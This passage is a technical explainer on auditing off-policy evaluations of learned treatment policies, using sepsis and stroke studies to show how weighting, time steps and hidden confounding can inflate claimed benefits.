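where r is the reward at that step, s′ is the next situation, the sum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Repeating the fit carries information about the final outcome back to earlier decisions. The policy's value is then the model's average prediction for patients at the start of their records, with the target policy choosing the action.

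With only one decision, this amounts to predicting each patient's outcome under the drug. The hospital's table gives 60% mortality for severe patients and 10% for mild ones, so the answer is again 35%.

The method does not need the doctors' probabilities, and it always produces a number, even where there are no relevant records. Suppose the doctors had treated all 500 severe patients. A model that assumes the drug changes everyone's risk equally would estimate no effect from the mild cases, and so would predict that 60% of severe patients die without the drug. If the true figure is 70%, the model has missed the drug's entire benefit, and its output would not show that the 60% depends on an assumption instead of records of untreated severe patients.

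Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches. They start with the model's prediction and use the weights to correct its errors on recorded cases. For a single decision,

V_DR = (1/n) Σ [V(xᵢ) + wᵢ(Yᵢ − Q(xᵢ, aᵢ))]

where V(x) is the model's prediction under the target policy. Take a poor model that ignores severity and predicts 50% mortality for everyone on the drug. It expects 200 deaths among the 400 treated severe patients, when 240 died, and 50 among the 100 treated mild patients, when 10 died. The weighted correction is (40 × 1.25 − 40 × 5) / 1,000, or −15 points, which brings the estimate to the correct 35%. A good outcome model would likewise rescue bad weights, because its errors within each group would average zero and leave nothing for the weights to distort.

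The doubly robust method still needs at least one of its two parts to be right, so its name can suggest more protection than it gives. If the evaluator combines the poor outcome model with the mistaken weight of 10 for mild patients, the estimate is 15%, which is further from the truth than the estimate from the outcome model alone (50%) or from ordinary importance sampling with the same weights (40%).

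### Sequences of decisions

Doctors in intensive care revise treatment every few hours. To evaluate a policy over a whole stay, importance sampling multiplies the ratios for every decision in it:

w = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

Suppose the target policy chooses one action at each decision, and the doctors have the same chance of choosing that action each time. Only patients whose doctors agreed with the policy at every decision keep any weight. The table shows how many of 1,000 records would remain on average.

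| Chance that doctors agree at each decision | 1 decision | 5 decisions | 10 decisions | 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 950 | 774 | 599 | 358 |
| 80% | 800 | 328 | 107 | 12 |
| 50% | 500 | 31 | 1 | 0 |

If doctors follow a policy four times out of five at each decision, then after 20 decisions only about 12 patients in 1,000 will have been treated according to it throughout, and only their records are informative about its effects. In one set of simulations in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026), the error closely followed the expected number of informative episodes, so collecting many more uninformative ones would have helped very little.

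Real records can be worse than the table because the remaining weights are unequal. In a stroke registry analysed in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 93.6. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) uses more favourable data from the Drink Less trial, whose designers set the probability of each action. The largest weight was 2.375, and the selected policy kept an effective sample size equal to 58.9% of the decision points. But each weight was for a single decision, not a product over a long sequence of decisions.

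Statisticians have ways to limit the problem. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward using only the decisions made before it, which helps when rewards arrive along the way but not when the only outcome is survival at the end. Evaluators can also cap large ratios, which steadies the estimate but biases it. Marginal importance sampling compares how often each policy reaches a given situation and takes a given action there. This avoids multiplying a long series of ratios, but it still requires records of those situations. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) applies this method to AI agents' operational logs and warns that more logs from the same policy may never bring the estimate to the right answer.

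For long sequences, a doubly robust estimator starts from fitted Q-evaluation and adds a correction at every step:

V_DR = V_FQE + Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ w̃ᵢₜ [rᵢₜ + γV(sᵢ,ₜ₊₁) − Q(sᵢₜ, aᵢₜ)]

Here w̃ᵢₜ is patient i's accumulated weight after decision t, divided by the total for all patients. When a few patients have most of the weight, most of the correction comes from them, and the rest of the estimate is the model's prediction.

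### The AI Clinician and its critics

Much of the experience with these methods comes from research on treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, which learned to recommend doses of both from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. It chose among 25 combinations of doses every four hours. Using weighted importance sampling, the researchers estimated that its policy would do better than the doctors, and reported that patients did best when the doctors' doses happened to match its recommendations.

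Comparing matching and non-matching patients gives weak evidence, because the same confounding that made the hospital's drug look lethal can distort the comparison. By this test, a policy of giving nobody the drug would look excellent, even though it would raise deaths from 35% to 40%.

Russell Jeter and colleagues also questioned the learned policies, arguing in 2019 that four-hour steps could miss rapid changes in a patient's condition. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* applied a later kind of algorithm to the same problem and showed that changing the patient measurements, the length of the time steps, the reward or even the random seed could alter the learned policy significantly. A claim about "the policy learned from the records" may therefore depend on arbitrary settings, and a claimant who tries many of them can report the most flattering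 result.

### What time steps do to the evidence

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained policies on the same 18,377 stays from MIMIC-III, divided into steps of one, two, four or eight hours. They set aside 15% of the stays, about 2,750, for the final test. These results are for one of their two training methods, with each policy tested at the step length used to train it.

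| Step length | Effective sample size | Estimated survival (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 48 | 95.8% (93.5 to 97.9) |
| 2 hours | 81 | 95.2% (92.6 to 97.1) |
| 4 hours | 162 | 94.9% (92.5 to 96.7) |
| 8 hours | 306 | 94.1% (92.0 to 95.7) |

With shorter steps, the policy and the doctors can differ at more decisions, which leaves fewer effective patients. Survival under the doctors was 94.1%, which lies inside all four intervals, so none of these results is good evidence of an improvement.

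Sun and Tang also found that, among candidate policies, estimated survival was close to 100% when the effective sample size was small and fell as it grew. A developer who picks the policy with the highest estimate will therefore tend to pick one whose estimate is based on very few patients. Sun and Tang guarded against this by requiring a minimum effective sample size, but had to choose the minimum by hand because no standard exists.

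Longer steps keep more effective patients but can make events appear out of order. Suppose a patient's blood sugar jumps at 1:10 pm, a doctor raises the insulin at 1:20, and the researcher groups everything from noon to 4 pm into one step. A common procedure treats actions in each step as responses to measurements from the step before, so the jump appears to come after the extra insulin, as if insulin had caused it. Frost and colleagues examined insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV, a later version of the database, and found that when a measurement and the adjustment that followed it fell into the same step, this kind of grouping reversed their apparent order in over 70% of cases.

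Frost and colleagues tested how this affects evaluation by training policies on data from 30 virtual diabetes patients and running them in the simulator that had produced the data. Fitted Q-evaluation was reasonably accurate on the original timings and on data interpolated to ten-minute intervals. On data grouped into two-hour or four-hour steps, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Every policy trained on four-hour steps did worse than the policy that had generated the data. The simulator spaced decisions at random, whereas doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates, so the size of the error may differ in real records. But 43 of the 50 studies in their review had regrouped or interpolated the data over time, and an evaluation on the altered data would not reveal the problem.

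Incomplete records can also bias an estimate if the evaluator wrongly treats the missing steps as accidental. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* notes that patients who died have shorter records in the AI Clinician's sepsis data, so the length of a record depends partly on the outcome.

### A language model's treatment policy

Effective sample sizes in recent work can be very small, and they depend on how the evaluator models the doctors. Sun and Tang excluded one of their two models of the doctors from the evaluation because it gave low effective sample sizes.

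*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to propose treatments as doctors would. Every four hours it generates eight proposals, and a separate numerical model selects the one with the best predicted outcome. Another model writes a rationale only after the choice, so a persuasive explanation cannot affect the treatment.

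They tested the policy on the records of 500 patients, scoring survival as +1 and death as −1, with a small discount for delay. The doubly robust estimate of the policy's value was 0.881, compared with 0.667 for the doctors. The difference was 0.214, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. Fitted Q-evaluation also gave the policy a higher value than the doctors, 0.685 compared with 0.567.

This result is weaker than its narrow interval and the agreement between two estimators suggest. The effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient held two thirds of the total weight. Pei and colleagues had to cap 47% of the individual ratios, though removing the cap barely changed the estimate. They also held the fitted models fixed when computing the interval, so it leaves out uncertainty about whether those models are right. If we ignore the discount, a gain of 0.214 would mean roughly eleven more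 survivors in every hundred, in a group where only fifteen died. That seems implausibly large, and Pei and colleagues say their figures do not estimate changes in mortality.

The estimator was also unreliable for other policies in the same study. A policy that chose treatments at random scored −1.498, below the worst possible score of −1. A policy in the style of the AI Clinician scored −0.517 by the doubly robust method and +0.646 by fitted Q-evaluation. Even a numerical model trained only to imitate the doctors had an effective sample size of 2.46, because small differences at each decision multiplied over the stay.

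Pei and colleagues took more care with overlap when they analyzed records of 571 patients from a second hospital. They reduced the choice to five vasopressor levels and blended each policy with local practice until the weights passed preset checks. The estimated gain fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. The data support this estimate better, but it describes a policy closer to what the doctors already did, and it does not establish any benefit.

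### Actions that the records barely contain

An evaluator has to decide what to assume about treatments that doctors rarely gave. ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark built from MIMIC-III, sorts patients into 713 conditions with 25 possible treatments each. It estimates the effects of a treatment only if doctors used it more than 20 times in that condition. This covers 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations. For the rest, the benchmark by default assigns the treatment the average effect of the better-recorded ones. Users can instead assume that the patient dies.

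Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, showed how much this choice changes survival estimates. Estimated survival when treatments are chosen at random is 78% under the default rule, about the same as for the doctors, and 1% under the other rule. The estimate for the doctors falls from 78% to 42% because they also used rare treatments.

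Alif and colleagues use the two rules as limits on a policy's value. The rule that assumes death gives the lowest possible value, whatever the rare treatments do. The default rule gives the highest, provided that rare treatments are no better than the common ones they stand in for. If one policy's lowest value exceeds another's highest, the first is better under that assumption. Among comparisons involving a policy that sometimes used rare treatments, this test gave a definite answer in 46.3% of cases. Without the assumption about rare treatments, only 6.6% had a definite answer.

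These limits deal only with rare treatments. Alif and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems with known answers. It made no mistakes on the sepsis simulator when they supplied the true effects of the common treatments. When they had to estimate those effects from records, about one in ten of the comparisons the method settled was wrong.

### What an overseer should ask for

Before considering the estimate, an overseer should ask for the records with their original timestamps, along with the rules for including patients and the definition of the outcome. Choices that look similar can produce quite different data. Sun and Tang's study and Pei and colleagues' study both drew sepsis patients from MIMIC-III using the same clinical definition, but mortality was 5.9% in the first group and about 15% in the second. *Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Data* (2022) followed the AI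 Clinician's data procedure and ended up with 17,621 stays instead of the original 17,083.

A developer may have good reasons not to release full records. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed that when the full records account for all confounding, the release may merge cases only if they have the same importance weight for each action. Otherwise, an outside evaluator can no longer identify the policy's value from the data in general.

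Suppose the hospital removed severity from its 1,000 records. An outsider would see that 250 of the 500 treated patients died, but not which deaths should count 1.25 times and which five times. Even if the outsider knew how likely the doctors were to treat patients at each severity, they could conclude only that between 31% and 69% of patients would have died if all had been treated.

Released data can be enough to compare two policies even if it can't be used to estimate the value of either one. For example, if both policies treat all younger patients alike, the hospital can withhold those patients' severity without affecting the comparison. When the released data is inadequate, adding labels can make it sufficient. In 24 tasks based on KuaiRec, a video-recommendation dataset, Lee and colleagues split each released record into up to 64 categories, and the typical uncertainty about which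 policy was better fell by 93%.

Their result suggests that developers with sensitive data could compromise by publishing each case's weights, action and outcome while withholding the history. This works only for the comparison the developer chose. An overseer who wants a different baseline needs new weights. Someone with access to the full records also still has to check that the weights are right.

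The overseer also needs the logged policy, which is the probability of each action in each situation. For doctors, these probabilities have to be estimated with a model, and the overseer needs evidence that the estimates are accurate. Developers of AI agents can avoid this estimation by recording the probability of each action when the agent takes it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) lists complete logs of actions, probabilities and outcomes among the requirements for evaluating agents in this way. Even complete logs do not help if the agent always acts the same way in the same situation, because they then contain no outcomes for the alternatives.

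Any estimate that uses weights should come with the effective sample size, the largest weight, the share of ratios capped and a confidence interval, for both the target policy and the baseline. No single cut-off works everywhere. In one set of advertising experiments in *Beyond IPS* (2026), the best estimator was off by 3.45% on average even when the effective sample size was about a tenth of its maximum. But an estimate with an effective sample size of two patients should be rejected unless the claimant can defend the outcome model on other grounds.

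Comparing estimators is useful because they fail in different ways. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) recommends checking methods based on weights against methods based on predicted outcomes, since disagreement can reveal bias or a badly specified model. For example, Pei and colleagues used two methods to evaluate the policy in the style of the AI Clinician. One method rated it far below the doctors and the other rated it above them, so at least one of those estimates must be badly wrong. Agreement is less informative, particularly between fitted Q-evaluation and a doubly robust estimator built on the same model. Any error in the timestamps will also affect both.

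Finally, someone other than the claimant should run the evaluation. The evaluator has to choose the time steps, the model of the doctors, the cap on the weights and the treatment of rare actions. The sepsis studies show that such choices can change the answer, so the evaluator should make them before seeing any results. The evaluator should then test the developer's final policy on records that the developer did not use to train or select it.

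## Auditing estimates for hidden differences between cases

Even a careful, independent evaluation of past records cannot detect hidden confounding, such as the unrecorded frailty in the hospital example, but an overseer can still ask how far it could move the estimate. It makes sense to start with no assumptions about how the doctors chose, and to add them only when the answer is too vague to use.

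### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski published the simplest bounds of this kind in 1990. The evaluator counts the recorded outcomes, then allows every missing outcome to take its best or worst possible value.

Of the hospital's 1,000 patients, 500 got the drug, and 250 of those died. Nobody knows how the other 500 would have fared on it. The AI system's policy of treating everyone would lead to 250 deaths if all 500 of these patients survived on the drug, and 750 if they all died. Mortality under the policy is therefore between 25% and 75%, regardless of what the doctors knew but didn't record.

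This is enough to refute a claim that only 20% would die, even allowing for sampling error of a little under three points either way in the lower limit. A claim of 24% would be too close to the lower limit to judge. The system's own estimate of 35% passes, but so would claims of 30% or 70%, so passing is very weak evidence for a claim.

By the same counting, mortality would be between 11% and 61% if nobody got the drug. Giving everyone the drug instead of no one could therefore prevent up to 36 deaths per hundred patients or cause up to 64. The range for the difference between always treating and never treating is always 100 percentage points wide and includes zero. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) accordingly describes Manski's bounds as too conservative to show which of two actions is better.

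The bounds are more useful when the baseline is current practice, because the hospital knows that 36% of patients died under it. Treating everyone would then prevent at most 11 deaths per hundred patients and cause at most 39. If a developer promised that treating everyone would save 15 more lives per hundred than the hospital's doctors do, the overseer could show by counting that the promise was false.

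The range narrows a lot if we assume that the drug never kills anyone who would have lived without it. The 390 untreated survivors would then also have survived with it, and mortality if everyone were treated would be between 25% and 36%. But a claimant who assumes this takes for granted much of what the overseer wants to check.

Long sequences of decisions make worst-case bounds almost useless, because every patient whose doctors departed from the policy even once has a missing outcome. In the earlier example, doctors agreed with the policy four times out of five over 20 decisions, so only about 12 patients in 1,000 followed it throughout, and the range would cover nearly 99 points.

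### Limiting the hidden confounding

Worst-case bounds allow for absurd possibilities, such as doctors who gave the drug to exactly those patients it would kill. A sensitivity analysis rules these out by assuming a limit on how much hidden information could have influenced the doctors. The evaluator then finds the limit at which the claim stops holding.

One common version is the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006. Write e(x) for the share of patients with recorded characteristics x who got the drug, and e(x, u) for the chance that a patient with those characteristics and hidden characteristics u would get it. The model assumes that

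1/Γ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Γ

for some number Γ of at least 1. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Γ is 2, hidden information can at most double or halve a patient's odds of treatment. Doctors treated 80% of severe cases, which is odds of 4 to 1, so an individual severe patient's chance could be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

This limit on the doctors also limits how the untreated patients could have fared on the drug. Compared with treated patients with the same record, they would have died at no more than Γ times the rate and survived at no less than 1/Γ times the rate. Suppose Γ = 2. Of the severe patients who got the drug, 40% survived, so at least 20% of the 100 untreated severe patients would have survived on it, and at most 80 would have died. Of the mild patients who got the drug, 10% died, so at most 20% of the 400 untreated mild patients, another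 80, would have died on it. With the 250 recorded deaths among treated patients, that makes at most 410 deaths if all 1,000 patients had taken the drug.

| Γ | Deaths if everyone gets the drug | Deaths if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 40% |
| 1.25 | 33.2 to 36.8% | 36.8 to 42.7% |
| 2 | 30 to 41% | 27.5 to 47% |
| 4 | 27.5 to 50% | 18.3 to 52% |
| No limit | 25 to 75% | 11 to 61% |

The drug's apparent benefit can disappear at Γ = 1.25, where unrecorded factors move a severe patient's chance of treatment only between 76% and 83%. The hidden frailty in the earlier example needed a slightly larger Γ, about 1.33, because it affected only severe cases. In that example, doctors gave the drug to 77% of the severe patients who died and 84% of those who lived, and this small difference made a useless drug appear to save five lives in every hundred.

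Whether a Γ of 1.25 is large depends on what the doctors could see. An auditor can judge this roughly by leaving out a characteristic that the hospital recorded and calculating the Γ needed to allow for it. Doctors treated half of all patients, but 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, so leaving out severity corresponds to a Γ of 4. An unrecorded factor with a far weaker influence than severity could therefore overturn the system's claim.

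Crude calculations can also make bounds wider than necessary. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning Under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the sharp (tightest valid) bounds on a policy's value under this model. The formula covers a single decision among any number of treatments. Earlier methods for choosing policies under the same model produced wider bounds and relied on an unstable search for the worst case.

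The hospital's severe cases show why a crude bound is too loose. Each treated severe patient normally stands in for 1.25 patients, and with Γ = 2 that weight can range from 1.125 to 1.5. A crude bound gives all 240 deaths the maximum weight, for a total of 360. But the 160 survivors must stand in for at least 180 patients, so the total would be 540, and there were only 500 severe patients. Requiring the weights to add up to 500 reduces the maximum to 320 deaths. For all 1,000 patients, this lowers the upper limit from 45% to 41%.

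Hess and colleagues extend the method to comparisons with an existing policy such as standard care, which are usually what an overseer wants. They leave the choice of Γ to expert knowledge or rules of thumb. The overseer should choose Γ with people who know how the decisions were made, before seeing the largest value at which the claim still holds.

A developer whose own AI system made the recorded decisions doesn't need to argue about Γ if the log contains everything the system used to choose its action, because hidden information then can't have influenced the choice. Making the log complete takes some care, since Namkoong and colleagues point out that even automated policies at technology companies often depend on inputs that nobody logs.

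### E-values

Medical papers more often report an E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. It is the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded factor would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome, after allowing for everything recorded, to explain the whole result. If RR is the estimated risk ratio, inverted if necessary so that it is at least 1, then

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

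For the hospital, a 40% risk of death without treatment against 35% with it gives a risk ratio of 1.14 and an E-value of about 1.55. A hidden factor that raised the risk of death by 55% and was 55% more common among untreated patients than treated ones could be enough to produce the apparent benefit. Severe illness, by comparison, multiplied the risk of death by six or seven and was four times as common among treated patients.

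The E-value of 1.55 and the Γ of 1.25 describe the same records but are not on the same scale. The sensitivity model behind Γ limits only the hidden factor's influence on treatment and allows the factor to predict death perfectly, whereas the E-value requires the factor to be strongly linked to both treatment and death.

An E-value also depends on the baseline, and it ignores sampling error unless someone calculates it for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. With present practice as the baseline, the comparison is 36% against 35%, and the E-value falls to 1.20. The confidence interval for the five-point benefit includes zero, so the E-value for the interval is 1, meaning that chance could explain the result without any hidden confounding.

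### Negative controls

Sensitivity analyses show how much confounding would matter but not how much there is. An evaluator can sometimes detect confounding with a negative control, which means repeating the analysis with an outcome that the treatment cannot have affected, or with an exposure that cannot have affected the outcome. Any apparent effect must then be due to bias or chance.

Suppose the hospital knows how many falls each patient had in the year before admission, which the drug cannot have prevented. If treated severe patients had fewer of these falls than untreated severe patients, the groups differed before treatment started, and frailty is a likely reason. The evaluator could also use a control exposure, such as a prescription for a mild skin cream, and check whether it appears to prevent deaths. If it does, doctors were probably more willing to treat minor complaints in patients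 they expected to live.

Failing such a test is stronger evidence of bias than passing it is of no bias. The hidden cause that worries the overseer must also affect the control outcome, so a test that uses falls would not detect bias from an unrecorded immune disorder. The test also needs enough patients to detect a bias as large as the claimed benefit.

A failed test can keep an evaluator from drawing a wrong conclusion about cause. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the stroke registry study mentioned earlier, tried to measure the effect of anticoagulants, drugs that reduce clotting, by comparing hospitals that prescribed them often with hospitals that rarely did. This comparison works only if the hospitals are otherwise alike in the ways that affect recovery. Ten of 28 checks on this found a difference, while chance alone would produce one or two. The study therefore did not interpret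 its estimate as causal.

### Confounding over many decisions

Small hidden influences matter much more when they affect a long series of decisions. Namkoong and colleagues show this with a deliberately simple case in which treatment has no effect. For example, suppose half of the patients are robust and will live whether or not they are treated, and the other half will die either way. At each decision, doctors treat robust patients 55% of the time and the others 45% of the time, but nobody records who is robust.

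The true survival rate is 50% under every policy. With unlimited records, weighted importance sampling would give these estimates:

| Number of decisions | Estimated survival, always treating | Estimated survival, never treating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | 73% | 27% |
| 10 | 88% | 12% |
| 20 | 98% | 2% |

Nearly all the patients who got treatment at all 20 decisions were robust, so a worthless treatment appears to save almost everyone. Namkoong and colleagues use a sensitivity model that compares two patients with the same record, and in that model this hidden difference corresponds to a Γ of only about 1.5 at each decision. They conclude that when hidden factors can influence every decision, critics can almost always question the estimate.

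An estimate is easier to audit if hidden information affected only one known decision. In an emergency department, for example, a doctor may decide whether to start antibiotics after noticing something that is not recorded, while later treatment follows protocols based on recorded vital signs. Namkoong and colleagues developed bounds for this situation and tested them in a sepsis simulator, where they knew the true answer. They compared starting antibiotics immediately with not doing so, over at most five decisions.

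With Γ set to 2 in the simulated data, ordinary estimates exaggerated the benefit of immediate antibiotics. The new bounds allowed for this and still correctly showed that antibiotics were better. With a true Γ of 5, the conclusion held until the analysis allowed for a Γ of 5.6. A naive method, which scales the estimate up or down by Γ, stopped supporting the conclusion at 1.75.

Namkoong and colleagues also simulated a course of speech therapy for autistic children that involved two decisions. In one version, the adaptive treatment was worse than the alternative, but the ordinary estimate ranked it higher. Their bounds at a Γ of 2 showed that confounding could account for the treatment's apparent advantage. In another version, the adaptive treatment was better, and the bounds confirmed this up to a Γ of 4.2.

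These results are encouraging for short sequences of decisions. But the evaluator must know which decision was confounded, and cannot confirm from the records that the others were not. Namkoong and colleagues also encountered poor overlap beyond about ten decisions.

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, calculate bounds for policies that run indefinitely. Their method allows for hidden factors that stay fixed, such as a patient's social circumstances, or that arise afresh at each step, but not for those that respond to earlier treatment. They explain that without this restriction the bounds might have to widen exponentially with the number of decisions. The restriction is hard to accept in intensive care, where a patient's unrecorded condition changes in response to treatment.

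### A rule for starting vasopressin

Two medical studies show how these audits work on real claims. The first concerns septic shock, in which sepsis causes a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors normally start with norepinephrine and may add a second drug, vasopressin, but they have little evidence from trials about when to add it.

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on the records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals to derive a rule for deciding, each hour for up to five days, whether to start vasopressin. It tested the rule on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. Among the outside patients, the rule would have given vasopressin to 87%, compared with the 31% who got it. It would usually have started vasopressin at a lower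 dose of norepinephrine, with a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37.

The rule's estimated reward, calculated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors', with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. The reward combines death with blood pressure, organ function, blood lactate and the norepinephrine dose, so the 31 points cannot be converted into a number of lives. For the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the interval ran from −48 to 129. The article gives no effective sample size. Overlap between the rule's decisions and the doctors' may have been poor, because of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule recommended it, only 338 got it in the hour the rule chose.

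Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared patients according to whether their doctors' decisions agreed with the rule, weighting the patients to adjust for recorded differences. In the outside hospitals, agreement was associated with lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). This is a more careful version of the comparison made for the AI Clinician, but hidden confounding can still distort it.

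The study, to its credit, checked this in several ways. Its E-value was 1.46, so an unrecorded factor linked to both agreement and death by a risk ratio of about 1.46 each could explain the whole result. The same formula gives only about 1.27 for the weaker end of the interval, 0.91. The records left out the source of the infection and how soon doctors dealt with it, and either could plausibly have that large an effect.

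The two negative controls showed no significant effect, but neither is very reassuring. One tested whether agreement with the rule predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours. The odds ratio was 1.17 (interval 0.94 to 1.44). Hidden frailty would make death more likely in odd and even hours alike, so this test could show no significant effect even if confounding were severe.

The other control replaced the learned rule with one that starts vasopressin two hours after shock begins, and gave an odds ratio for death of 1.10, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.30. This suggests that agreement with an arbitrary rule doesn't automatically look beneficial. But starting vasopressin at two hours could itself help or harm patients, so nobody knows in advance whether its true effect is zero.

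The benefit also depended on choices in the analysis. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward equal weight. Reducing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio to 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). Adding hospital and intensive-care unit characteristics gave an odds ratio of 0.87 in the largest dataset (interval 0.75 to 1.01). Kalimouttou and colleagues describe that as consistent with their main result. The direction is the same, but the interval now includes 1, which would mean no effect.

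Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, praise the study's outside testing and the breadth of its checks but criticize its data, reward and comparison rules. The records lacked important influences on survival, including whether patients got the right antibiotics in time. The reward deducted 20 points for a death and added one for each reduction in norepinephrine, so repeated small improvements could outweigh a death. The simple rules that Kalimouttou and colleagues used for comparison started vasopressin unusually late, which made them easy to beat. Murray and colleagues also thought the benefit was larger than earlier trials would suggest. Pooled trials of vasopressin and related drugs gave a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04).

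A later analysis of two of the same databases did not find a clear benefit either. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared patients who got vasopressin within about three hours of shock with similar patients who stayed on norepinephrine alone. In the larger database, mortality was 1.6 points higher with vasopressin, with an interval from 7.8 points lower to 5.5 points higher. The E-value was 1.24. The study did not test the learned rule, and the interval is wide enough to include a worthwhile benefit. The paper also cites another observational study that found a benefit from starting vasopressin within six hours.

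More direct evidence came in October 2026. Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) reports that a study of 3,959 patients in 13 US hospitals found no benefit from starting vasopressin earlier. Europa Press' *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026) attributes what appears to be the same study to Intermountain Health in Salt Lake City.

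It is probably the VASSPR trial, which randomly assigned hospitals to one of two strategies and later switched each hospital to the other. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial sets the thresholds for starting vasopressin at 0.1 and 0.4 micrograms of norepinephrine or its equivalent per kilogram per minute. Doctors could depart from the assigned strategy when they thought a patient needed it.

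This result makes the estimated benefit harder to believe, because the learned rule differed from the doctors mainly by using vasopressin earlier and much more often. It does not refute the rule, which also considers organ failure, lactate and time since shock began, and so could do well by choosing the right patients even if starting early does not help on average. Kalimouttou and colleagues said that the rule needed randomised trials before doctors used it at the bedside.

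### A stroke policy and a misleading reward

The low E-value in the vasopressin study was a fair warning, but *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* describes a case in which a high E-value was misleading. The study trained policies to choose drugs that prevent clots, with or without cholesterol-lowering statins, for 44,894 stroke patients in a Korean registry. The reward depended mainly on disability three months later, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

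Fitted Q-evaluation scored the learned policy 0.0069 higher than the doctors (p = 0.048). With an added penalty for patients who deteriorated in the first three days, the gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), with an E-value of 18.37. An overseer who saw only those figures might conclude that no plausible confounder could explain the gain, and might not realize that it corresponds to only about 0.06 of a point on the disability scale.

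The study then predicted each patient's outcome from their condition on arrival and subtracted the prediction from the reward, so the policy earned credit only for doing better than expected. It did the same for early deterioration. The gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). When outcomes were measured after a year, the gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

Subtracting a prediction can change the answer, as the hospital's records show. Overall, 62% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones died. In the naive comparison, treated patients had 28 more deaths per hundred than untreated patients. Subtracting the death rate expected from each patient's severity changes this to 3.2 fewer. An estimate that compares patients of the same severity gives five fewer deaths per hundred with or without the subtraction, because the prediction is the same under both policies. A large change therefore suggests that the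 original estimate had not fully allowed for how ill patients were at the start. The study calls this problem reward-embedded confounding, because the reward carries information about initial severity.

The E-value did not reveal the problem because it measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain away the estimate, assuming the analysis has handled the recorded factors properly. The hospitals had recorded patients' initial severity, but the evaluation used it incorrectly.

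The E-value of 18.37 also relied on a conversion that the study acknowledges is non-standard. The formula needs a risk ratio, but the study had a difference in average reward. It divided that difference by its standard error and used the exponential of the result as the risk ratio. This turned a gain of about 2.2 standard errors into a risk ratio of about 9.4. A more precise estimate of the same tiny gain would therefore get a higher E-value. The E-value for the gain of 0.0101 was 18, 36 or 302, depending on how many of the 15 evaluation runs the study counted as independent. An overseer should ask for the risk ratio behind any E-value, and reject a ratio derived from statistical significance.

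The correction can also remove part of a real effect, because it subtracts predictions fitted to past patients, which already include some of the benefit of the treatment those patients received. That is why the hospital's naive comparison recovered only 3.2 of the five lives saved. For the stroke data, the study estimates that the correction could remove up to 27% of a real effect. Allowing for that raises the gain left after correcting only the three-month outcome from 0.0033 to 0.0045, which is still very small.

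Initial severity may not explain the whole fall either. The corrected reward also dropped a separate penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery, and the learned policy changed along with the reward. Correcting only the three-month outcome, with the penalty for early deterioration unchanged, moved the estimate from 0.0101 to −0.0065. A change that large suggests that the estimate is unstable as well as confounded. The interval around the final estimate of 0.0025 runs from −0.002 to 0.007, so the results don't rule out a gain as large as the one the study first found.

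Other analyses in the same study support its caution. A simpler method, without reinforcement learning, estimated a benefit from statins that shrank by 75% after the same correction. None of the treatments compared significantly reduced repeat ischaemic strokes (those caused by clots). Among patients with an irregular heartbeat, those on anticoagulants had slightly more repeat strokes of any kind, despite adjustment for recorded differences. The study attributes this to doctors giving the drugs to sicker patients and to a comparison group of only 527.

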